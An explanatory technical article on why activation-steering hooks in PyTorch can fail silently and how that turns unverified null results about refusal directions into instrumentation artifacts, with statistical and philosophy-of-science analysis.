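# Silent hook failures in activation-steering experiments and the false null results they produce

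## What is activation steering, and how does a hook carry it out?

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the values it computes as it runs, without changing its weights or the prompt. A researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen point partway through the computation, and the rest of the computation continues from the altered state. The usual tool is a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs.

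Some people use activation steering to control a model, for instance to make it refuse fewer harmless requests. Others use it as an experiment. If pushing along an internal direction changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour. But a hook can fail without an error message, and the resulting output looks just like that of a model that does not use the direction.

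### The residual stream and the steering edit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes how a transformer works in five steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers transforms these vectors. A final linear map and a softmax turn the last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software then picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

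Steering happens inside the stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each part as taking its input through a linear projection and adding its result back to a running total, called the residual stream. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Each token position has its own residual stream vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

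This additive design makes the residual stream a natural place to intervene. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer enters the sum in the same way as a layer's own output, and every later layer can read it. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, which a layer can do by writing the negative of what is there.

Write h for the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. The steering edit replaces it with

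h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes the other way.

The most common recipe for v is a difference of means. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use it under the name contrastive activation addition and credit it to earlier work by Turner, Panickssery and their co-authors. The researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, say a set A of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones. She runs the model on all of them, records the activation at the final token of each prompt at the chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

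v = (1/|A|) Σ_{x in A} h(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_{x in B} h(x)

Whatever the two sets have in common roughly cancels, and the remainder points from "harmless" towards "harmful". If the sets also differ in some other way, such as length or topic, v includes that difference too.

An invented two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. If the harmful prompts average (3, 1) and the harmless ones average (1, 1), then v = (2, 0). Steering a token with h = (1, 4) at α = 1.5 adds (3, 0), which gives h′ = (4, 4). The added vector has length 3 and h has length about 4.1, so the edit is about 73% as long as the original activation. This ratio describes the steering strength better than α alone, because the lengths of v and h vary between models and layers, and the same α can therefore produce a small relative change in one case and a large one in another.

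Besides v, the researcher therefore chooses the layer, the token positions to edit, and the dose. She can add v at different positions from those where she measured it. For example, she can measure v only at final prompt tokens and then add it at every token of a new conversation.

### A forward hook, step by step

A hook applies the formula to h while the model is running. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, represents a model as a tree of modules. A module is an object that holds weights and has a method, forward(), that computes an output from an input. Each transformer layer is a module that contains smaller modules for attention and the MLP. Users can attach a hook to any of these modules, including, according to PyTorch's notes, ones they did not write.

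Steering can also be done without hooks. The original code for contrastive activation addition replaced the model's layers with custom wrappers that add the vector. The documentation of Steering Vectors, an open-source steering library, gives two reasons for preferring hooks: a new wrapper has to be written for each model and layer type, and it changes the model's architecture, which can surprise users who don't know about it. A hook changes the forward pass without changing the architecture.

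A complete steering run can be this short:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    return output + alpha * v

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(steer)
reply = model.generate(**prompt, max_new_tokens=50)
handle.remove()
```

Here `layer` is the module for the chosen transformer layer, `prompt` is the tokenized prompt, `alpha` is the dose setting, and `v` is the steering vector.

The first two lines define the hook. PyTorch calls it with the module, a tuple of the module's positional inputs, and the output that `forward()` has just computed. The hook receives keyword inputs only if the researcher requests them when attaching it. In the simplest case, the output is a single tensor, a block of numbers whose dimensions are the batch, the token position and the width of the residual stream. The vector `v` has only the width dimension, so PyTorch adds it at every token position. Some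 models' layers return a tuple with the residual stream as its first item. The hook then has to edit that item and return the whole tuple, because PyTorch passes outputs to hooks unchanged.

The fourth line registers the hook. This stores the function in a dictionary on the module and returns a handle for removing the hook later. The function has not run yet, and the model has not changed.

On the fifth line the model generates text, and each time its code reaches the chosen layer it executes something like `layer(x)`. In Python, using an object as if it were a function runs that object's \_\_call\_\_ method. This detail matters a good deal, because the code that runs hooks sits in \_\_call\_\_ and not in forward(). Whoever writes a module writes forward(), but whoever uses the module has to go through \_\_call\_\_, and according to a developer note from PyTorch hooks depend on this indirection.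 Inside \_\_call\_\_ the order is as follows:

1. Any pre-hooks run. These are hooks that see the inputs before forward() does and can change them.
2. forward() runs and produces an output.
3. Any forward hooks run, and each may change the output.
4. \_\_call\_\_ returns the result to the code that asked for it, and the next layer takes it from there.

In PyTorch's source code, the third step stores the current result in a variable and loops over the hooks, passing the result to each. If a hook returns anything other than None, that value becomes the new result; otherwise PyTorch keeps the old one. A Python function with no return statement returns None. Two hooks on one layer therefore act in sequence, with the second receiving any replacement the first returned. The None rule is convenient for hooks that only record activations, such as one that collects h(x) for the difference of means.

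The last line removes the hook. Without that line, the vector would affect every later run of the same model, including the unsteered baseline. PyTorch's notes demonstrate adding and removing hooks on a toy module with three inputs and three outputs. The first number of the output is −0.5059 with no hooks, −0.5752 with a pre-hook that adds 1 to the input, and −1.0980 when a forward hook is added too. After the hooks are removed, it is −0.5059 again.

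A hook fires when PyTorch calls it during a run. In the script above, it fires many times because generating a single reply takes many passes through the layer.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Generating a 50-token reply to a 200-token prompt takes 50 passes through the stack. The first pass, called the prefill, processes all 200 prompt tokens together, and the prediction at its last position supplies the first token of the reply. Each of the other 49, called decode passes, takes in only the newest token and produces the next one. The hook therefore fires 50 times, once on a tensor with 200 positions and 49 times on a tensor with a single position.

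A decode pass can process just one token because the software has stored what it needs from the earlier ones. Attention uses three vectors per token, a query, a key and a value, each of which is a linear projection of that token's residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues describe it, the match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much attention flows between them, and the values carry the information that moves. In a model that writes from left to right, each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it, so later tokens can't change its key and value. The software therefore computes keys and values once per layer and stores them in the KV cache. The cache doesn't include the residual-stream vectors they were computed from.

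The effect of a steering edit therefore depends on when it is applied as well as where. Suppose a hook edits the output of layer 12 during prefill. Layer 12 has already computed its keys and values from its unedited input, so the cache entries for layer 12 and all the layers below it are the same as in an unsteered run. Layer 13 and the layers above it compute their keys and values for the prompt tokens from the edited stream, and these stay in the cache for the rest of the reply.

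If the researcher registers the hook only after prefill, the prompt's cache entries are unedited at every layer, and the hook adds the vector only to the new tokens as the model processes them one at a time. If she instead removes the hook after prefill, the new tokens don't get the vector, but they still attend to the prompt's steered keys and values. The three set-ups are different experiments, but a paper might describe any of them as "adding v at layer 12".

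If generation runs with the cache switched off, each pass processes the whole sequence again, 200 positions the first time, 201 the next, and so on up to 249. The hook edits every position on each pass.

### Reading a direction and using it

Researchers often find a steering direction by training a probe. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property, such as whether the prompt contains a harmful request, from the model's activations. If the probe does well on prompts it has not seen, the activations contain information about that property that a simple readout can extract.

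That leaves open whether the model uses the information. A probe reads the whole residual stream vector, while a single attention head works with a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions according to Elhage and colleagues, and two components can work in subspaces that do not overlap. Information stays in the stream until something deletes it, so a probe can easily find a property left over from earlier computation even when no later component that matters for the answer reads the direction encoding it.

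Steering tests whether a model uses information in its activations by changing them and observing the model's behaviour. Much of the case for linear directions in language models rests on combining probing and steering results. Braun reviews work in which linear probes find single vectors that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and intervening along those vectors changes the matching behaviour.

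Experiments by Bigelow and colleagues show what a positive result looks like. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from Meta, whether it would say statements chosen to test for personas, such as a psychopathic or a narcissistic one. The answer that fit the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so that a general lean towards "Yes" would not be mistaken for the persona. They measured the probability the model gave to each answer while varying the size of the steering edit and the number of example exchanges in the prompt, up to 128. The probability of the persona's answer rose along an S-shaped curve as the number of examples increased, and larger edits shifted the curve further. This dependence on the size of the edit is good evidence that v changes something the model uses to produce its answers.

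In the opposite outcome, steering changes nothing. Suppose a probe identifies harmful requests from layer 12 activations with high accuracy. The researcher builds v from the same data, adds it at several doses, and finds that the model refuses 40% of a test set with or without steering. The normal reading is that the model represents harmfulness at layer 12 but does not use that representation in deciding whether to refuse. This reading treats the result as a causal null, meaning that behaviour did not change even though the edit was in place. A careful author will limit the claim to the layer, positions and doses she tried, and may add that steering effects vary from prompt to prompt even for vectors that work on average, as Braun stresses. But the normal reading also requires that h actually became h + αv in the computation that produced those answers, and in a script like the one above,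 the only evidence of that is that six lines of Python ran without an error.

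## What does a null result show if the intervention may not have arrived?

An unchanged refusal rate gives no evidence that the steering vector reached the model, so the researcher needs separate evidence that it did. A positive result provides some of that evidence itself, because without the edit the refusal rate would change only by chance.

### From the script to the score

For steering to change a score, eight things have to happen in order:

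1. The researcher attaches the hook to the model that runs, and not to another copy of it.
2. PyTorch calls the hook during the run.
3. The hook computes an edit that is not zero.
4. The surrounding code keeps the edit instead of carrying on with the old tensor.
5. The edit lands at the intended layer and tokens.
6. The activations of later layers change.
7. The probabilities of the output tokens change.
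8. The score changes.

A null result means that the score did not change. The chain from intervention to score can break at any step, and the right name for the null result depends on which step failed. A silent no-op is an intervention that changes nothing and raises no error. An instrumentation artifact is any result caused by a fault in the apparatus rather than by the model.

| Where the chain broke | What the model computed | What the null is |
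|---|---|---|
| The hook sat on another copy of the model, never ran, added zero, or lost its edit to later code | The same as without steering | A silent no-op, and so an instrumentation artifact |
| The edit landed at the wrong layer or tokens | Something other than the intended run | An instrumentation artifact |
| The edit arrived, but the behaviour did not change | The intended run | A causal null |
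| The behaviour changed, but the scoring code missed it | The intended run | An instrumentation artifact |

A hook can fire without changing anything. If the steering coefficient alpha is zero, for example, the hook fires 50 times during a 50-token reply and has no effect. A null result is evidence about the intended intervention only if the intended edit was present, at the intended tokens, in the tensor that the intended computation used. An edit at the wrong layer fails this condition even though it changes the model's activations. The null may be sound for that layer, but a researcher who meant to edit layer 12 will report it as a result about layer 12.

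Steering can also change the model's output probabilities without changing the score. Suppose it lowers the probability that a reply opens with a refusal from 0.9 to 0.7. If the software always picks the most probable token, the text stays the same and so does the refusal rate. The same run is then a causal null for the refusal rate and a positive result for the refusal probability.

These definitions are harder to apply when an edit arrives but is removed one layer later. Suppose a hook adds αv to the output of layer 12, and layer 13 cancels it by writing −αv, so that from layer 14 on the stream is the same as in an unsteered run. The edit still counts as delivered, because layer 13 took it as input, and the null is causal, because the model's own weights removed the vector. Now suppose instead that the researcher has registered a second hook on layer 12, which runs after the steering hook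 and replaces its output with a saved copy of the original activations. The stream at layer 14 is again the unsteered one, but layer 13 never received the vector, so the intervention was a silent no-op. The researcher can tell the two cases apart by comparing activations at the input to layer 13, but not by comparing them only at layer 14.

Exact cancellation is an idealisation, because layer 13 would already have computed keys and values from the edited stream, and later tokens could still attend to them. Even a clean causal null of this sort would not show that the model does not use v. A model that removes v has some components that respond to v, and the same edit a few layers later might change the refusals.

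### What the null counts against

Written out, the inference from a null goes like this:

1. If the direction helps cause the behaviour and the apparatus works, the score changes.
2. The score did not change.
3. So either the direction does not help cause the behaviour, or the apparatus did not work.

To conclude from a null result that the direction does not help cause the behaviour, the researcher must also assume that the edit reached the model's activations, the dose was large enough, the test set had enough prompts, and the scoring was sound.

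Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argues that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because he needs other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, he learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

One of Duhem's examples is a null result. F. E. Neumann held that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener predicted that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But his prediction also relied on assumptions about the detector. He assumed that the blackening of a photographic plate indicates the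 intensity of the light, and that this intensity is measured by the mean kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that the missing bands are consistent with Neumann's hypothesis if intensity is measured by mean potential energy instead.

Duhem thought physicists could not avoid this problem. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, and contrasted him with a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. A steering researcher is much closer to the watchmaker. She can check whether the tensor at layer 12 contains αv by reading it, without any view on what causes refusals. She then has to trust the code that reads the tensor, and the same bug could in principle affect both that code and the steering code. She still relies on assumptions, but they are far easier to believe than the one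 she started with.

Duhem also describes a physiologist who cuts an anterior root of a spinal nerve to see whether the animal loses movement but keeps sensation. Steering looks like the same kind of direct intervention on a working system, but the physiologist can see that he has cut the nerve. Someone who calls `register_forward_hook` and then reads the model's replies has not directly observed whether the hook changed the activations.

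Researchers can't check every assumption about their apparatus, but they have reason to check that the intervention was delivered before they check most other assumptions. Many faults crash the script or turn the output into nonsense, so the researcher goes looking for the cause. A hook that fails silently leaves the output fluent and the scores unchanged, which is exactly what the hypothesis of no effect predicts.

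### Would the test have found an effect?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a general rule for such cases. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that data that agree with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. She calls this "bad evidence, no test". Her *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025) gives a stronger version: data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it passed a test that would probably have turned up evidence against it just if it were false.

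Suppose an experiment tests the claim that the direction has no effect on refusals. When the hook works, the experiment has a 90% chance of detecting an effect if there is one, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there isn't. When the hook fails, the chance of a significant difference is 5% whether or not the claim is true, so a null result is no evidence for the claim.

Usual calculations of statistical power don't account for the possibility that the intervention never arrived. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* applies Mayo's idea to tests that find no significant difference. Such a test probes the hypothesis of no effect well against a particular alternative if that alternative would very probably have produced a more extreme result. A researcher who calculates 90% power from the number of prompts has to assume that the edit arrives in order to conclude that the test meets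 this condition.

Mayo also distinguishes a poorly tested claim from an improbable one. A null result from an unchecked hook leaves the claim of "no effect" poorly tested. That claim may still be quite likely for other reasons, for example because most directions do nothing to refusals, but the researcher can't cite her experiment as evidence for it.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar requirement into a tool for debugging groups of language-model agents that work together on a task. The tool guesses which step made a task fail, edits the plan or the instruction at that step, and reruns the task three times from there. If at least two runs succeed, the guess counts as validated. It counts as refuted only if at least two runs carried out the edited instruction and still made little or no progress. If the agents mostly failed to carry out the instruction, the verdict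 is "inconclusive".

Across three sets of failed tasks, between 29% and 67% of the trials were inconclusive. In the set with the highest share, 48 of 72 trials were inconclusive and only 10 were refutations, so counting the inconclusive trials as refutations would have raised the total to 58. In one inconclusive case, the edit instructed a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added the tool and improved the agent's handling of PDF files, edits of the same kind solved the task, so the repair was workable but had not been delivered the first time.

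These percentages don't measure how often hooks fail, because Ma and colleagues edited messages, which an agent can ignore or misread. They also used another language model to judge whether the agents had followed the messages. The rule is easy to apply to activations, where a researcher can check delivery by comparing numbers.

### How much a possible fault costs

A Bayesian calculation shows how quickly the value of a null falls. Let the researcher start with a probability of 0.5 that the direction has an effect of the size she designed the experiment to find. Keep the power at 0.9 and the false-positive rate at 0.05, and let f be the probability that the hook is dead. If it is dead, the result is null with probability 0.95 whatever the truth about the direction. So

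P(null | effect) = 0.95f + 0.1(1 − f)

P(null | no effect) = 0.95

The equal priors cancel in Bayes' theorem, which leaves

P(effect | null) = P(null | effect) / (P(null | effect) + 0.95)

The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a positive result.

| f | P(null given effect) | P(effect) after a null | P(effect) after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
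| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the hook is certain to work, a null result lowers the probability of an effect from 0.5 to about 0.10. If there is a 20% chance that the hook silently failed, the same result lowers it only to 0.22, and if the chance is 50%, only to 0.36. Positive results remain almost as reliable over the same range. A lab that never checks its hooks can therefore often be wrong about the effects it rules out, even if most of the effects it reports are real.

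The row for f = 0.2 also illustrates Duhem's point, since a null result counts against both the effect and the hook. It raises the probability that the hook was dead from 0.20 to 0.31. A real effect still has a probability of 0.22, and most of that, about 0.16, comes from the case in which the hook was dead. About 0.07 comes from the case in which a working experiment missed the effect by chance. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.)

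Running the same script on more data does not fix this. Suppose the researcher repeats the experiment ten times on fresh prompts and gets ten nulls. That would be almost impossible if the effect were real and the hook worked, but a dead hook would be dead in all ten runs. If the probability f of a dead hook is 0.2, the probability of a real effect falls from 0.22 after one null to 0.17 after ten, and stays there however many more she runs. Nulls from one script can favour "no effect" by a factor of at most 1/f, here 5. She can get stronger evidence only by lowering f, for instance by reading the edited tensor to check that the intervention arrived.

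The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If a good probe and earlier steering results had put it at 0.8, a null with f = 0.2 would lower it to 0.53, so the effect would still be more likely than not.

These values of f are illustrations, not estimates of how often hooks fail. A follower of Mayo might also object to the averaging, since on any particular run the hook either worked or did not, and the test was either capable of detecting an effect or worthless. That is true of each run, but the experimenter still needs to find out whether the hook worked.

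### When the edit reaches only some of the items

A hook can also work for only part of the test set, such as the first prompt in each batch of eight. If only a fraction π of the items gets the edit, the average effect shrinks from δ to πδ. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it grows by a factor of 1/π².

Suppose steering would raise refusals from 40% to 60% if it reached every prompt. Detecting that increase with 90% power takes about 127 prompts per condition, if the two conditions use separate prompts. If steering reaches only half the prompts, refusals rise to just 50%, and the power with 127 prompts per condition falls to about 36%. Getting back to 90% power takes roughly four times as many prompts, or about 64 times as many if steering reaches only one prompt in eight.

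π and f are easy to confuse because they can weaken a null result by the same amount. If the edit reliably misses 20% of prompts, power falls from 0.90 to about 0.73, and a null result leaves the probability of an effect at 0.22. A 20% chance that the hook is dead leaves it at 0.22 too. Adding prompts helps only in the first case, where about 200 per condition make up for the ones the edit misses.

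The same arithmetic applies to clinical trials, where some patients do not follow their assigned treatment. Penn State's *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* divides the planned sample by (1 − R_O − R_I)², where R_O is the share of the treatment group that stops the treatment and R_I is the share of the control group that starts an effective one. With 10% stopping and 20% starting, a planned 200 patients per group becomes 409. In steering, R_I is the share of baseline runs that also get the vector. If the researcher forgets to remove the hook before running the baseline, R_I is 1 and the difference between the conditions vanishes, even though every edit arrived.

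Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, analysed experiments that assign a treatment at random but don't control who takes it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by assignment, whether or not they took the treatment. Compliers are the people who take the treatment if and only if they are assigned to it. Dividing the difference in average outcomes between the two groups by the share of compliers gives the effect on compliers. In an example from EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, the difference is 40 and 80% of people are compliers, so the effect on compliers is 50. This calculation requires that assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment.

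The estimate of the effect on compliers also goes wrong if some people do the opposite of what they were assigned to do. The effect on these "defiers" enters the estimate with a minus sign, and de Chaisemartin (2017) warns that the result can be very misleading. A sign error on some prompts causes a similar problem in steering. If half the prompts get +v, half get −v, and they respond equally in opposite directions, the average effect is zero at any sample size.

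FEM-PrEP, a trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV, enrolled 2,120 women in South Africa, Kenya and Tanzania. The investigators stopped it early because the drug showed no effect, which *Medroxyprogesterone acetate levels among Kenyan women using depot medroxyprogesterone acetate* attributes to poor adherence. The participants had reported excellent adherence, according to *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*. But fewer than 40% of the uninfected women in the drug group had evidence of recent pill use, according to *The effectiveness of tenofovir-based pre-exposure prophylaxis for prevention of HIV acquisition*. *Rethinking HIV prevention to prepare for oral PrEP implementation* puts efficacy in other trials at 80–92% among people with the drug in their blood. Registering a hook is like handing out the pills, in that a separate check, like the blood test, is needed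 to show whether the intervention arrived.

The comparison with clinical trials breaks down in several places. One is that patients fail to take the drug individually, so some still take it, and dividing the measured effect by π, the fraction treated, gives a usable estimate. A dead hook fails for every prompt at once, so π is zero, the correction divides zero by zero, and there is no treated subgroup from which to estimate the effect.

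Patients also choose whether to comply, and that choice is often related to their health. *Informative noncompliance in endpoint trials* (Snapinn, Jiang and Iglewicz, 2004) used data from five published trials to show that the usual assumption of independence is often untrue. Missed edits can also follow a pattern. If a hook misses long prompts, and the harmful requests are the long ones, π alone does not describe what went wrong.

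Delivery can also be partial. *The effect of poor compliance and treatment side effects on sample size* reports that non-compliers in the Lipid Research Clinics Trial still got 35.2% of the compliers' cholesterol reduction. An edit that reaches only some tokens of each prompt is likewise a partial dose. The factor 1/π² doesn't cover partial doses, because behaviour need not respond in proportion to dose. On an S-shaped curve like the one Bigelow and colleagues found, half the dose can have nearly the full effect or almost none.

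Doctors can use intention-to-treat analysis to learn what happens when they prescribe a drug to patients who may not take it, but researchers don't need to know the average effect of trying to register a hook. The closer parallel is a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not meaningfully worse than an old one. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, point out that non-adherence often raises the chance of claiming non-inferiority. Similarly, careless delivery of the intervention helps a researcher who hopes to show that a direction does nothing, so she has less motive to fix it than a researcher looking for an effect.

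## Why would a hook never be called?

PyTorch runs a forward hook inside the `__call__` method of the module object it is attached to, while Python is executing the model's code. The hook never fires if the model computes the layer's output without calling that object, if the researcher attached the hook to a different object or removed it too early, or if a compiled or recorded program runs instead of the Python code. Most of these cases produce no error. Models often contain modules that a given run does not use, so PyTorch does not treat an unused hook as a fault.

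### Code that bypasses the layer's call

The simplest way to skip a hook is to call `forward()` directly:

```python
class Block(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        x = x + self.attn(x)
        return x + self.mlp.forward(x)
```

If a model's code calls `self.attn(x)` but `self.mlp.forward(x)`, a hook on `attn` fires and a hook on `mlp` does not, although both calls return the right numbers and neither raises an error or warning. Writing `model.forward(**prompt)` in a researcher's own script does less damage because it skips only the hooks on the outermost module. The model's code still calls layer 12 in the usual way, so a hook there fires. The harmful call is more likely to be inside the model code, which the researcher may never have read.

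A parent module can also use a child's weights without calling the child at all:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    return F.linear(x, self.out_proj.weight, self.out_proj.bias)
```

PyTorch's own attention module, `MultiheadAttention`, never calls its output projection, `out_proj`, as a module, so a hook registered there never runs. A user reported this in the PyTorch forum thread *Pytorch Transformer doesn't work with register_forward_pre_hook*. The user registered the same printing function on `out_proj` and on the model's final linear layer, then ran the model. The output was valid, but only the final layer's hook printed a line. A reply explained that `MultiheadAttention` passes the parameters of `out_proj` to a function that does the whole attention computation. The user asked whether there was a systematic way to find such modules, and the person replying knew of none beyond attaching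 hooks and looking at what they print.

The input to an attention layer's output projection is the outputs of all the heads side by side, so a pre-hook there is the natural way to edit a single head. If that hook is never called, a researcher who tries to zero a head will see no change in the model's behaviour and may conclude that the head does nothing. A hook on the attention module itself does get called, but by then the projection has already mixed the heads together.

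### Fused fast paths

Even a hook on the whole attention module can be skipped. PyTorch's `TransformerEncoderLayer` has a fast path that replaces its ordinary code with a single optimized operation. The layer passes all its weights, including those of its attention module `self_attn`, to that operation and never calls `self_attn`.

PyTorch's *TransformerEncoderLayer* lists the conditions for the fast path. The model must be in evaluation mode, and gradients must be off or unnecessary for every tensor involved. The input must be batched, with the batch dimension first, and the activation function must be ReLU or GELU. Other conditions apply to masks and the two normalization steps. An ordinary inference script can easily meet all these conditions.

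In the forum thread *`register_forward_hook` doesn't work for NestedTensor*, the poster wanted the attention weights from the last layer, but the hook on `self_attn` recorded nothing. At first, passing the model to another function seemed to have broken the hook. A more controlled test showed that the hook failed only in evaluation mode with gradients off. It worked in evaluation mode with gradients on, and in training mode with or without gradients. The poster took almost six hours to trace the problem to the fast path.

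A hook can therefore fire when tested in a notebook with gradients on, but not be called in the real evaluation. The failure isn't visible in the model's output because the fast path computes the same function up to rounding.

Newer versions of PyTorch skip the fast path if the encoder layer, or any module inside it, has a forward hook or pre-hook. The same script can therefore give a null result on an old installation and an effect on a new one. The documented list of conditions for the fast path does not include this one. Most current language models define their own layer classes, so this fast path matters mainly for encoders built from PyTorch's own layers. Any optimization that replaces a layer's code with one fused operation can bypass hooks in the same way.

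### The wrong object, the wrong name or the wrong time

Sometimes the layer runs normally but the hook is on another copy of it:

```python
runner = copy.deepcopy(model)
model.layers[12].register_forward_hook(steer)
runner.generate(**prompt)
```

The two models have identical weights, but only `model` has the hook. Reversing the first two lines would give the copy its own dictionary of hooks that includes `steer`. Steering would then work, but calling `remove()` on the original handle would leave the copy's hook in place.

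The same mistake is easy to make with an inference engine, a program that runs models quickly for many requests. A researcher might load a model in an ordinary PyTorch script to compute the steering vector, then load it again in the engine to generate replies. A hook on the first copy has no effect on the second.

A wrapper is less dangerous if it keeps the original module objects inside it. In the forum thread *Distributed Data Parallel doesn't remove hooks*, a user wrapped a small network in PyTorch's `DistributedDataParallel`, which trains a model across several processes, and the hooks survived on both processes in the test. Wrapping can still change the names of the modules, which matters to any script that finds layers by name:

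```python
for name, module in model.named_modules():
    if re.fullmatch(r"transformer\.h\.12", name):
        module.register_forward_hook(steer)
```

This pattern matches the Transformers library's module names for GPT-2. In Llama models the corresponding layer is `model.layers.12`, so the loop finishes without registering a hook. If the researcher had written `model.transformer.h[12]` instead, Python would have raised an `AttributeError`.

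*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simplified listing with the same weakness. vLLM Hook is a plug-in for reading and changing the activations of models in vLLM, an open-source inference engine. The listing loops over the model's modules and registers a hook on each one whose name passes a matching function. It sets the flag `_hooks_installed` to true before the loop starts, so if no name matches, the flag is still true even though the model has no hooks. The full software may guard against this, but anyone who copies the pattern should count the matches.

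Hooks can also disappear before the model runs. Many scripts put steering inside a `with` block that registers the hook at the start and removes it at the end:

```python
with steering(model, v, alpha):
    replies = (model.generate(**p) for p in prompts)
scores = [score(r) for r in replies]
```

The round brackets on the second line create a generator, which computes each reply only when later code uses it. That first happens on the last line, after the block has ended and the hook has been removed, so every reply is unsteered. Python raises no error. With square brackets instead, the model would generate all the replies inside the block.

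### Hooks and torch.compile

`torch.compile` makes a model faster by compiling its Python code. One component, Dynamo, traces the code and collects the tensor operations for a compiler. On later calls, PyTorch runs quick checks called guards to test whether the compiled program's assumptions still hold, for example about the shape of the input. If the guards pass, PyTorch runs the compiled program directly. Otherwise, Dynamo traces the code again and PyTorch compiles another version.

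Module hooks once had no effect in compiled programs, according to Constable (2023) in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, a PyTorch documentation page last updated in January 2026. Dynamo now also traces `__call__`, so it encounters any hooks. Constable writes that hooks should work by default if the user installs them before calling `torch.compile` and does not change them afterwards.

The trouble starts with later changes. A setting named `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards` is True by default, which means that no guard checks the modules' hook dictionaries. This saves time on every call, but PyTorch then goes on using the old program when the hooks change:

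```python
fast = torch.compile(model)
baseline = fast(x)
model.layers[12].register_forward_hook(steer)
steered = fast(x)
```

The second call to `fast` runs the program that PyTorch compiled for the first, so `steered` equals `baseline`. This happens partly because `__call__` skips its hook-handling code when a module has no hooks and calls `forward()` directly. A program traced at that moment has no step that could run a hook added later.

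PyTorch's *Skip nnmodule hook guards by default (#98371)*, which describes the code change that introduced this default, acknowledges that the change leaves "silent correctness issues". The developers reasoned that most users have no hooks and should not incur the overhead of guards, and that the most common use of hooks, registering them before compilation and never removing them, would work anyway. They also added a warning, but it appears when a user registers a hook before compiling, even though that usage works. They had no way to warn about a hook that a user adds later, so that usage fails without a warning.

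A researcher who needs to switch hooks on and off can set the option before the first compiled run:

```python
torch._dynamo.config.skip_nnmodule_hook_guards = False
```

PyTorch then recompiles when the hooks change, and the extra guards make each call somewhat slower. With the default setting, removing a hook is as unreliable as adding one. If the first compiled run included steering, the program keeps adding the vector after `handle.remove()`, so a later "unsteered" baseline is steered too.

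If PyTorch recompiles the model for a reason unrelated to the hook, the hook can run on some prompts and not others. Suppose the researcher runs her baseline on one 200-token prompt, registers the hook, and then tests prompts of many lengths. By default, PyTorch compiles the first version for that exact input shape and compiles again when the shape changes. The second trace goes through `__call__` and includes the hook. Prompts of exactly 200 tokens can then go unsteered while the rest get the vector.

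An older fault affected modules that Dynamo records as single units without tracing what is inside them. *Graph-break on allowed modules if they have hooks (#97184)*, another description of a PyTorch code change, explains that hooks on these modules fired during tracing but were missing from the compiled program. Tensor operations inside a hook could still end up in the program, so a line that added a vector might keep working, while a line that printed a message would run only during tracing. The change made Dynamo leave such modules out of the compiled program whenever they have hooks, which Constable warns can slow a model down considerably.

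Some hooks contain code that Dynamo can't trace. In the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user reported that marking the hooks with `@torch._dynamo.disable` seemed to work, and a reply called this reasonable. The decorator makes Python run the hook normally while the rest of the model stays compiled. It adds no guard on the hook dictionary, so the researcher still has to register the hook before the first compiled run.

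### TorchScript

TorchScript is an older system for compiling PyTorch models, and people often repeat that it drops hooks. That was true at one time. A reply in the forum thread *Register_forward_hook is not supported on ScriptModules* includes a short demonstration, in essence:

```python
m.register_forward_hook(my_hook)
m(x)
scripted = torch.jit.script(m)
scripted(x)
```

Compiling a module loses its forward hooks, according to a reply in one discussion thread. In the example code, the hook runs on the second line but not on the fourth, and no error appears. The person who started the thread had instead tried adding a hook to a module that was already in TorchScript form, which did produce an error message.

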